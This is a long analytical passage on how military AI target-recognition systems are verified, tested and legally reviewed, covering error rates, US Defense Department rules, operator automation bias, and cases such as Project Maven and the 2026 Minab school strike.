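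Sari reads the treaty's duty to verify as applying to the particular person or object that the attacker will strike, which is a problem for any argument based on averages. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives must still establish whether the object on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. Sari finds the same approach in court rulings. Judges who examined the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeal judges refused to infer whether attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place.

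The group Article 36 adds that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Commanders can choose to spare someone who fits the description of a target, and the group considers it unacceptable to give up that choice in advance by writing the decision into a program.

Average error rates still matter in a particular attack because the attacker has to judge how far to trust the information about each object. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, applying the legal definition and establishing which individual person or object is the target. A detector's error rate is relevant mainly to assessing reliability. A commander who knows that two out of three alerts are wrong can't reasonably attack based on an alert alone. A low error rate removes that objection but isn't enough to make an attack lawful.

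Even the reliability figure may not apply to the attack in question. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A detector that is right in 99% of all scenes may be wrong in most scenes with smoke, so the 99% figure could be a poor guide for a commander considering an attack in smoke.

### Distinction by the whole attack

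In *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, a paper on defences against drones, Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) argue against requiring developers to prove that a machine-learning component can distinguish civilian from military objects. They think such a proof gives a false sense of compliance, because respect for the rule of distinction depends on the context of an attack.

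The truck example supports their point about context. Suppose a commander uses the same detector on a closed military road with 50 military trucks and only ten other vehicles. It will give about 47 correct alerts and on average 0.1 wrong ones, so choosing this place raises precision from 32% to 99.8%. But the commander also needs evidence for that choice, because if 500 civilian cars are on the road as people flee a nearby town, the detector will give about five wrong alerts and precision will fall to about 90%.

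Janssens and Middeldorp also warn that a fixed accuracy target gives manufacturers a reason to manipulate results. In their hypothetical example, an army buys a radar system that supposedly detects small drones with at least 85% accuracy. The manufacturer trained it only on data from clear, dry weather, and an employee altered the figures to reach the target. During a hailstorm the system triggers too early, the commander responds at the wrong moment, and the defenders lose their base. Janssens and Middeldorp propose that developers register their research design in advance and register later updates, so that buyers can see what an accuracy figure covers.

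Some requirement for proof should remain, because commanders need to know a detector's limits before they can compensate for them. Developers can report recall and false alarms for visible classes in stated conditions. Commanders can then combine these figures with what they know about the traffic in the area.

Lawyers disagree about when the attacker must finish verifying a target. The ICRC's view is that the user must do so before activating the weapon. Sari objects that nobody can fully verify a target that the weapon hasn't yet found, and concludes that the duty continues until the weapon has identified a particular person or object. If Sari is right, the weapon's own recognition step would be part of the verification that the law requires, and its error rate at that place and time would help determine whether the attacker had done everything feasible.

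## Testing and legal review of military recognition systems

A commander can account for a detector's error rate only if someone measured it before the weapon was fielded, in conditions similar to those the commander faces. Armed forces gather this evidence through a sequence of tests, legal reviews and approvals, and the United States has published detailed rules for its process.

### From requirement to fielding

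The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and also "semi-autonomous" ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A new autonomous weapon normally goes through these steps:

1. Developers plan realistic tests that include enemy countermeasures, and lawyers complete a preliminary review.
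2. Three senior officials decide whether formal development may begin. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets.
3. In developmental tests, engineers compare the weapon with its specification and look for unexpected behaviour.
4. In operational tests, troops use it in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts.
5. Lawyers complete a full review.
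6. Three senior officials, two of whom hold the same posts as in step 2, decide whether to field it.
7. The armed service that owns the weapon watches for changes in its surroundings, data and use, and tests later modifications.

In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals. The directive's testing requirements apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how the department buys it. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected and complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must stop or request operator input.

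The directive doesn't set a maximum error rate. It requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and adds that this doesn't mean never engaging targets. It calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for all parts of a weapon that don't use AI. For the AI parts, it applies that phrase only to the department's ethical principles, which include reliability and minimising unintended bias. Developers could therefore follow this wording without stating a figure such as SMIRK's 93%.

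The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives government testers more practical advice, although it isn't binding. It warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, inconsistent or impossible to test. It also points out that taking the operator out of continuous control moves responsibility for safety to designers, developers and testers. Its advice covers four areas that matter for recognition:

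- **Data.** Testers have to ask whether the data are realistic, secure and sufficient, because a network's performance in untested scenarios is unknown.
- **Simulation.** The guidebook recommends using it extensively, along with live trials and exercises that mix real and simulated forces. Simulated results need their own validation against real ones.
- **Adversarial tests.** Testers take the enemy's part and look for ways to make the system fail.
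- **Runtime assurance.** A runtime monitor keeps the system within set limits during use.

The guidebook also recommends assurance cases (the defence term for safety cases) and instruments that record the system's internal decisions during a test. A hit on the right truck is weak evidence if the recording shows that the software responded to the road beside it.

The guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", which would include software that only marks suspected targets on an operator's screen. The directive similarly exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior approval, even if the software finds, tracks and prioritises targets, as long as an operator selects them. Both documents therefore rely on the operator as a safeguard, so it is important to test how well operators catch the software's mistakes.

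### What a legal reviewer needs from engineers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty begins while the state is still studying or developing the weapon. The United States isn't a party but requires legal reviews under its own rules. The Protocol doesn't prescribe a method, and states don't have to publish the results.

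The reviewer of an autonomous weapon has to know what it will select as a target, which only tests can establish, because the reviewer can't assume, as with a rifle, that a soldier will choose each target.

| What the reviewer needs | Why an overall score is not enough | Limit that may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Intended targets and everything else that fits the target profile | Perfect recognition of a truck doesn't reveal who is using it | Types of target |
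| Intended places, seasons and traffic | The same false-alarm rate produces more wrong alerts where civilians are common | Areas of use |
| Misses and false alarms in each condition, with the number of independent trials | An average can hide failure in smoke or at night | Weather and light |
| Known failures and their causes | The enemy or the surroundings may reproduce them | Warnings, or a ban in certain conditions |
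| How long the weapon stays active and how reliably it stops | Legal status can change after activation | Maximum duration |

If engineers have no test results for a condition, the reviewer should treat the error rate there as unknown. For example, if they have tested a weapon only in the desert, they have no evidence to support its use in a town.

### How a test result becomes a restriction

Suppose developers put an improved version of the earlier truck detector in an autonomous weapon. Testers show the detector independent samples of local civilian vehicles. The officials who approve the weapon will accept at most one expected strike on a civilian vehicle per 100 missions, or 0.01 per mission. All the figures are invented.

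| Condition | Civilian vehicles shown | Wrong alerts | 95% upper limit on wrong alerts | Civilian vehicles allowed per mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 6,000 | 0 | 0.05% | 20 |
| Clear night | 1,500 | 3 | 0.52% | 1 |
| Smoke or dust | 200 | 8 | 7% | 0 |

The last column divides 0.01 by the upper limit and rounds down to a whole vehicle. On a clear day:

0.01 / 0.0005 = 20 vehicles

If a road carries at most 20 civilian vehicles an hour, the officials could approve one hour of use there on a clear day. Two hours could expose up to 40 vehicles, which would exceed the limit. The officials would have to rule out night-time use on any road with regular civilian traffic, and all use in smoke or dust.

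Suppose the testers also show the weapon 40 army ambulances built on the same chassis as the truck, and it classifies 30 of them as trucks. Shorter missions would put fewer ambulances at risk, but the weapon would still attack most of those it encountered. The officials could remove that truck model from the target profile or require an operator to confirm each target.

These restrictions work only if commanders know how much traffic to expect and the weapon reliably stops after an hour. The figure of 0.01 is a policy choice, since the law doesn't set one. A reviewer who agreed with the ICRC could reject even the daytime use if civilian vehicles might reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon.

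### Why retraining may reopen the review

The Department of Defense directive requires a legal review when a service modifies a weapon. A variant of an approved weapon also needs new senior approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. The directive doesn't define how large a change to an algorithm must be to count as substantial.

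Retraining is a difficult case because it can change every parameter while leaving the network design and the list of targets the same. The directive requires extra tests for new or revised "operating states", such as a new search mode, and possibly a repeat of the operational test if the weapon can switch between states in new ways. A retrained detector might add no states but mistake different vehicles for trucks than the old version did. A list of changed software functions wouldn't reveal this, so testers need to compare the two versions' errors in each condition.

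The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. A service may need to correct a dangerous error or respond to a new enemy tactic within days. But quick retraining doesn't shorten the time needed to collect evidence. In the example above, the daytime approval depends on 6,000 civilian vehicles without a wrong alert. Stored recordings can supply some of that evidence, but developers need new trials if the camera or the surroundings have changed.

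A workable rule would reopen the legal review whenever new evidence no longer supports an existing limit. If the retrained version produced two wrong alerts among the 6,000 vehicles, the upper limit on its wrong-alert rate would rise to about 0.105%, and the weapon could encounter only nine civilian vehicles per mission. Its approved time on the road would fall from an hour to less than half an hour, even if its average accuracy had improved.

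A change in operating policy can matter as much as new software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, which its maker says can recognise and track targets by itself. The maker's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still approve each attack. If a commander dropped that step, the software would stay the same, but tests of the drone with an operator would no longer apply. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons forbids commanders to make such a change without specific approval.

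### Testing the operator and the machine together

Suppose an operator approves 98% of both correct and wrong alerts. The original truck detector gave about 47 correct alerts and 100 wrong ones, so precision after the operator's review would stay at 32%. The review would add a delay and stop only about 2 of the 100 wrong alerts.

An operator may approve nearly every alert out of carelessness or because the detector is usually right. If 99% of a detector's alerts are correct, an operator who catches every mistake will still approve 99% of them. Testers can tell the two cases apart by inserting alerts they know to be wrong and counting how many the operator rejects. Airport security services do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

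In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with an imperfect automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag certain events, students using it responded to only 59% of them, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. Some students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. An operator could similarly overlook a bus full of civilians because the software hasn't marked it, so tests have to include missing alerts as well as wrong ones.

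Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a task closer to targeting, in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice slightly, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the effects may differ in size among soldiers. The result is still a reason to test operators with the training they will receive, because a short course could leave them overconfident in the system.

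How often testers insert errors also affects the result. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. An operator who expects a mistake in every second alert will probably look more carefully than one who has seen 99 correct alerts in a row. If testers insert one error per 100 alerts, they need 6,000 alerts to include 60 errors. If operators reject all 60, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence that operators catch at least 95% of such errors, provided the decisions are independent. Sixty decisions by one tired operator aren't independent, so the test should use many operators and shifts.

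The seeded errors should also resemble the detector's real ones. An operator can easily reject a false detection of a tractor in bright sunlight, but may see a truck in smoke no better than the software does. Testers can use recordings that the detector got wrong, as long as they know what was really there. They should give operators the same screen, workload and time to decide as in combat. They should also test operators without the software, because otherwise they can't tell whether it improves decisions.

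If a weapon acts unless an operator stops it, catching an error helps only if the operator does so in time. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let people end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Testers should therefore count the wrong engagements that operators stop before the weapon fires. Such tests may become more important. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

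### Changes at the Pentagon in 2025 and 2026

A June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an updated directive on autonomous weapons, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Just Security reports a 90-day deadline, so some of the 2023 requirements described here may have changed.

The Pentagon has also shrunk the office that independently checks operational tests, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Under the directive, this office approves operational test plans for major programmes and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing had risen to 45 posts by September 2025. The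 number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, and by February 2026 the office covered only 15 of about 110 efforts in a fast-track purchasing scheme.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the staffing changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them, rather than for lack of staff. The auditors warned of a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but did not confirm a case. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asks Congress to consider whether to explicitly require oversight of fast-track programmes. The directive still requires the services to test those weapons, but often no one independent will check how they do it.

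Hegseth defended faster purchasing in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A base without working drone defences is in danger while officials review them, so delay also carries risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a memorandum on such defences. Under the memorandum, lawyers must generally finish reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and services may skip a repeat safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy.

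Ten days may be enough to review a complete file of results for each condition, but not to collect missing results, so the safeguard depends on lawyers being free to say that they don't have the information they need. The rule on repeat reviews also works only if somebody compares a retrained version's errors with those of the previous version before deciding that the change isn't material.

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created in September 2026 to speed up the use of autonomous systems, will use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat can reveal conditions that no test range contains. But troops who destroy a vehicle from a distance often can't find out who was inside, so a record of successful strikes may include strikes on civilians whom the system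 misidentified.

### The United Nations text and secrecy

According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text of the experts' September 2026 report restricts systems that can't comply with the law, but the final changes removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. States still need tests to find out whether a weapon can comply, but the text no longer names the main properties those tests should measure.

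Box IV of an earlier draft introduced its requirements as coming "in addition to" states' legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete those words because it wanted the measures to become law. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines, and the United States sought flexibility on human judgement.

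Outsiders cannot easily assess national guidelines if the test results are secret. In 2026, the Pentagon's test office removed its public reports from its website, including some that had been available for years. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes the official reason, that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. Two members of Congress objected that publication helps get critical faults fixed, and the article notes that the law requires the office to publish its annual reports.

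An enemy could reproduce the conditions in which a detector fails, so the argument for keeping a list of them secret is strong. There is much less reason to withhold the number of trials, how testers chose the scenes, or whether operators took part. The Pentagon could publish those details and give the failure list only to cleared reviewers outside the programme, who could then check whether the limits on the detector's use match the test results.

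## What military use has shown

The Pentagon publishes few test results and official findings are rare, so outsiders learn how recognition systems perform in war mainly from journalists, United Nations investigators and groups that record civilian casualties. Some of the evidence comes from named people and much of it from anonymous officials, while some widely repeated claims are inferred from the order of events.

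### Project Maven's 60%

Project Maven, an American programme begun in 2017, has used vision software to find people, vehicles and other objects, first in drone video and later also in satellite images. Military staff use the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir, to view imagery, intelligence and proposed targets together. The accuracy figure usually quoted for Maven, roughly 60%, is for object recognition, not the whole platform.

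Bloomberg published the figure in February 2024. Military Times, which attributes it to Pentagon data, gives 84% for human analysts and less than 30% for Maven in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have been old by then. Bloomberg Businessweek's *AI warfare is here* (2024) opens with a scene from 2020 of soldiers from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and an AI program searching the same satellite pictures for targets.

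Pentagon data reported by a news organisation are better evidence than an anonymous estimate, but the figures come without the number of images, the types of object or the definition of a correct answer. The 60% could be recall, in which case Maven missed 40 of every 100 objects, or precision, in which case 40 of every 100 alerts were wrong. Wrong alerts endanger civilians more directly. The overall figure depends on the share of images taken in bad weather or poor visibility, which is also missing.

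Other figures for Maven vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report of about 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and building types one week into combat trials in the Middle East in December 2017. The journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* is much less favourable. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that early detections were wrong more than half the time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson puts the first models below 30% on new terrain in uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures could all be right if the first trial used familiar scenes, but they may also measure different things.

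In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a similar failure in a separate Air Force experiment, according to Military Times. He said a targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. An operator who trusted those scores would have greatly underestimated how often the program was wrong. Simpson blamed the failure on the wrong training data.

No newer official measurement of Maven's accuracy appears to be public. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* presents 60% as Maven's targeting accuracy in the 2026 war with Iran and concludes that two in five targets contained serious errors. That figure almost certainly dates from 2024. Even a new recognition score wouldn't support that conclusion, because the target list for Iran included many fixed sites that analysts had catalogued years earlier.

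### The school in Minab

One of those sites was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead. Iranian authorities have given totals from 155 to more than 175, according to a commentary by Hudson.

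The strongest official finding comes from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September 2026 the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike the same day. The mission also found that the United States had failed in its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Its report isn't binding. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had achieved nothing for human rights.

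The Pentagon opened its own inquiry in March but had not published it by late September, although the officials who described it to Bloomberg said it was nearly complete. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether the military used Maven to identify the school as a target. Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has not answered publicly. Most of what follows about events inside the military therefore comes from unnamed officials.

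The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website. But the main American target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

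An analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't linked to that database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that the staff who prepared the strike used satellite imagery about seven years old that didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures, since an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the image was older than reported or not sharp enough, or whether the staff saw the changes without realising what they meant.

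The first day's plan left little time to recheck targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, and staff used Maven to prepare much of the target list in minutes, work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Central Command, which carried out the strike, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

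According to the same officials, some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This resembles the automation bias found in experiments, except that the staff apparently trusted the software to perform a check that nobody had established it performed. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and one unnamed person says it has already caught some anomalies.

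None of these reports shows that software chose the school by itself. The site entered Maven with its old military classification and came out as one of the recommended first-day targets. People had classified the site and approved the strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) drew on former military officials and other mostly unnamed sources to argue that human analysts were at fault and that AI would probably not have made this error. The first claim fits the later accounts, but the second is speculation, since Maven handled the site record and nobody has reported that it gave a warning.

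### Correct recognition, wrong target

A perfect building recogniser could have correctly labelled the school at Minab "two-storey building beside a naval base", but that label would not show how people were using the building. The images contained clues to its use, and software that compared old and new pictures could have flagged the walls and the playground for a person to examine. Albergotti reports that reviewers could request such a comparison, though it's unclear whether anyone did. Other changes in use can't be seen from above, such as when families take shelter in an empty barracks.

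A validation plan for a targeting system has to cover the site record as well as the image. Each record needs the date of the latest image and the date someone last confirmed the site's use. Testers could insert sites known to have changed use, then count how many the staff and software catch while working at the speed of a real campaign.

Extra reviewers, like a second sensor, help much less if they all miss the same things. If five reviewers each catch half of all outdated records, about 3% of those records get past all five when the reviewers work independently. Close to 50% could get past them if they all rely on the same record and the same old picture. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally all help review a target, but The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage.

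Vehicles pose a similar problem. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) bases its account of Maven's role on Manson's book. A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from working at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm.

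The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the detector found a real vehicle with farm workers in it. That detection would count as a success in a recall test and as an improvement on the human observers.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article also compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. He wrote it with Airwars, a British group that documents civilian casualties from air strikes and has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny gives these figures:

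| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also rose 2.4-fold, so minimum deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. About 9 of 64 strikes had reported harm before, compared with about 32 of 153 after. If the underlying share had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four, so even the claim that individual strikes became more harmful has only weak support.

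Dividing deaths by strikes can also hide an effect. If Maven helped forces find more targets and strike more often, which was one of its aims, it could have raised total deaths without making any strike more dangerous.

But several other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". After that, the military no longer needed near certainty that a strike there would spare civilians, and lower-ranking commanders could approve attacks. The military also used more private contractors. Part of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

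How many of the 153 strikes used Maven's algorithms remains classified, as Shabibi acknowledges in *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of the article. According to Kraus's review, the special forces in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they found it sometimes useful for spotting people and vehicles. Some of the strikes in the "after" period therefore probably did not use it.

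The official death toll is far lower than Airwars's. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia by early 2020, a woman and a child killed on 1 April 2018. The command reopened its investigation of that strike in 2025 after civil society groups supplied new information. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* explains that the command accepts responsibility only when most of the available evidence points to it. Its figures therefore leave out cases it can't confirm. Airwars counts documented reports, which can miss deaths that nobody reported and may include some that other forces caused.

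Palantir told Shabibi that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. Airwars has a public record, but any link between its counts and Maven is inferred from timing. Shabibi says that other factors contributed and that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support that limited claim but can't show that Maven increased harm.

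### Camouflage in Ukraine

Ukrainian evidence on recognition comes mostly from people who build and fly drones. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives against targets in the open. Matviyuk has direct experience and no obvious commercial reason to understate what his products can do. But he did not say how many trials, which types of vehicle or what distances his estimate covers, so it can't be treated as a test result.

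The two figures probably measure different things, although Military Times treats Maven's 60% as confirmation. A drone closing in on a vehicle that a person has already found is doing a different task from software searching satellite images. Matviyuk's remark also concerns only misses, and he gave no figure for false alarms. All the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times, including Aero Center, said an operator makes the final decision to strike.

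American forces began using Maven to help Ukraine in 2022. According to Kraus's review, the 18th Airborne Corps gave Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. These figures don't include how many of Maven's suggestions the soldiers discarded, how many targets Ukraine attacked or what the attacks hit.

### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of occasions on which a mistake was possible. For Maven, the second number is missing at nearly every stage.

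| To calculate | Investigators need | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | All real targets in view, including those nobody noticed | No campaign figures |
| Precision | All alerts, and what each object really was | No campaign figures |
| How well people catch errors | All wrong alerts, and how many of them people rejected | Anecdotes, such as an officer's memory of accepting one suggestion after another |
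| Rate of mistaken strikes | All AI-assisted strikes, and whom or what each one hit | Some strike totals, individual cases and outside casualty counts |

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all the American strikes. The one strike on the Minab school is less than 0.01% of the 13,000, but nobody has published a check of the other strikes, so the error rate is unknown. The Minab error also began in a database, so the percentage doesn't measure recognition accuracy.

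Even a complete count of mistaken strikes wouldn't reveal how good the software is. Suppose that 130 of 13,000 strikes hit the wrong target. These two invented cases both lead to that result:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets proposed by the software | 13,200 | 26,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 330 | 13,130 |
| Wrong proposals that people rejected | 200 | 13,000 |
| Strikes | 13,000 | 13,000 |
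| Strikes on the wrong target | 130 | 130 |

In case A, 2.5% of the software's proposals are wrong, and people catch 61% of the errors. In case B, about half are wrong, and people catch 99%. If commanders cut review time, mistaken strikes could rise to at most 330 in case A, but to thousands in case B. This difference matters more as the software gets faster. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that adding language models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds.

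The military may not have these numbers either. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said weeks after American air strikes in Iraq in February 2024 that the command had been using computer vision to identify possible threats (Newswav, *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*). The military later accepted that the strikes had unintentionally killed a civilian, whom the investigators identify as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes.

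If that answer is accurate, the military can't compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't. It would first have to record, for each target, whether software proposed it, what the software reported and what the reviewers changed. Investigators would then have to examine a random sample of strikes, including those that drew no complaint. By the zero-failure bound, even if a sample of 300 strikes contained no mistakes, a campaign of 13,000 could include up to about 130.
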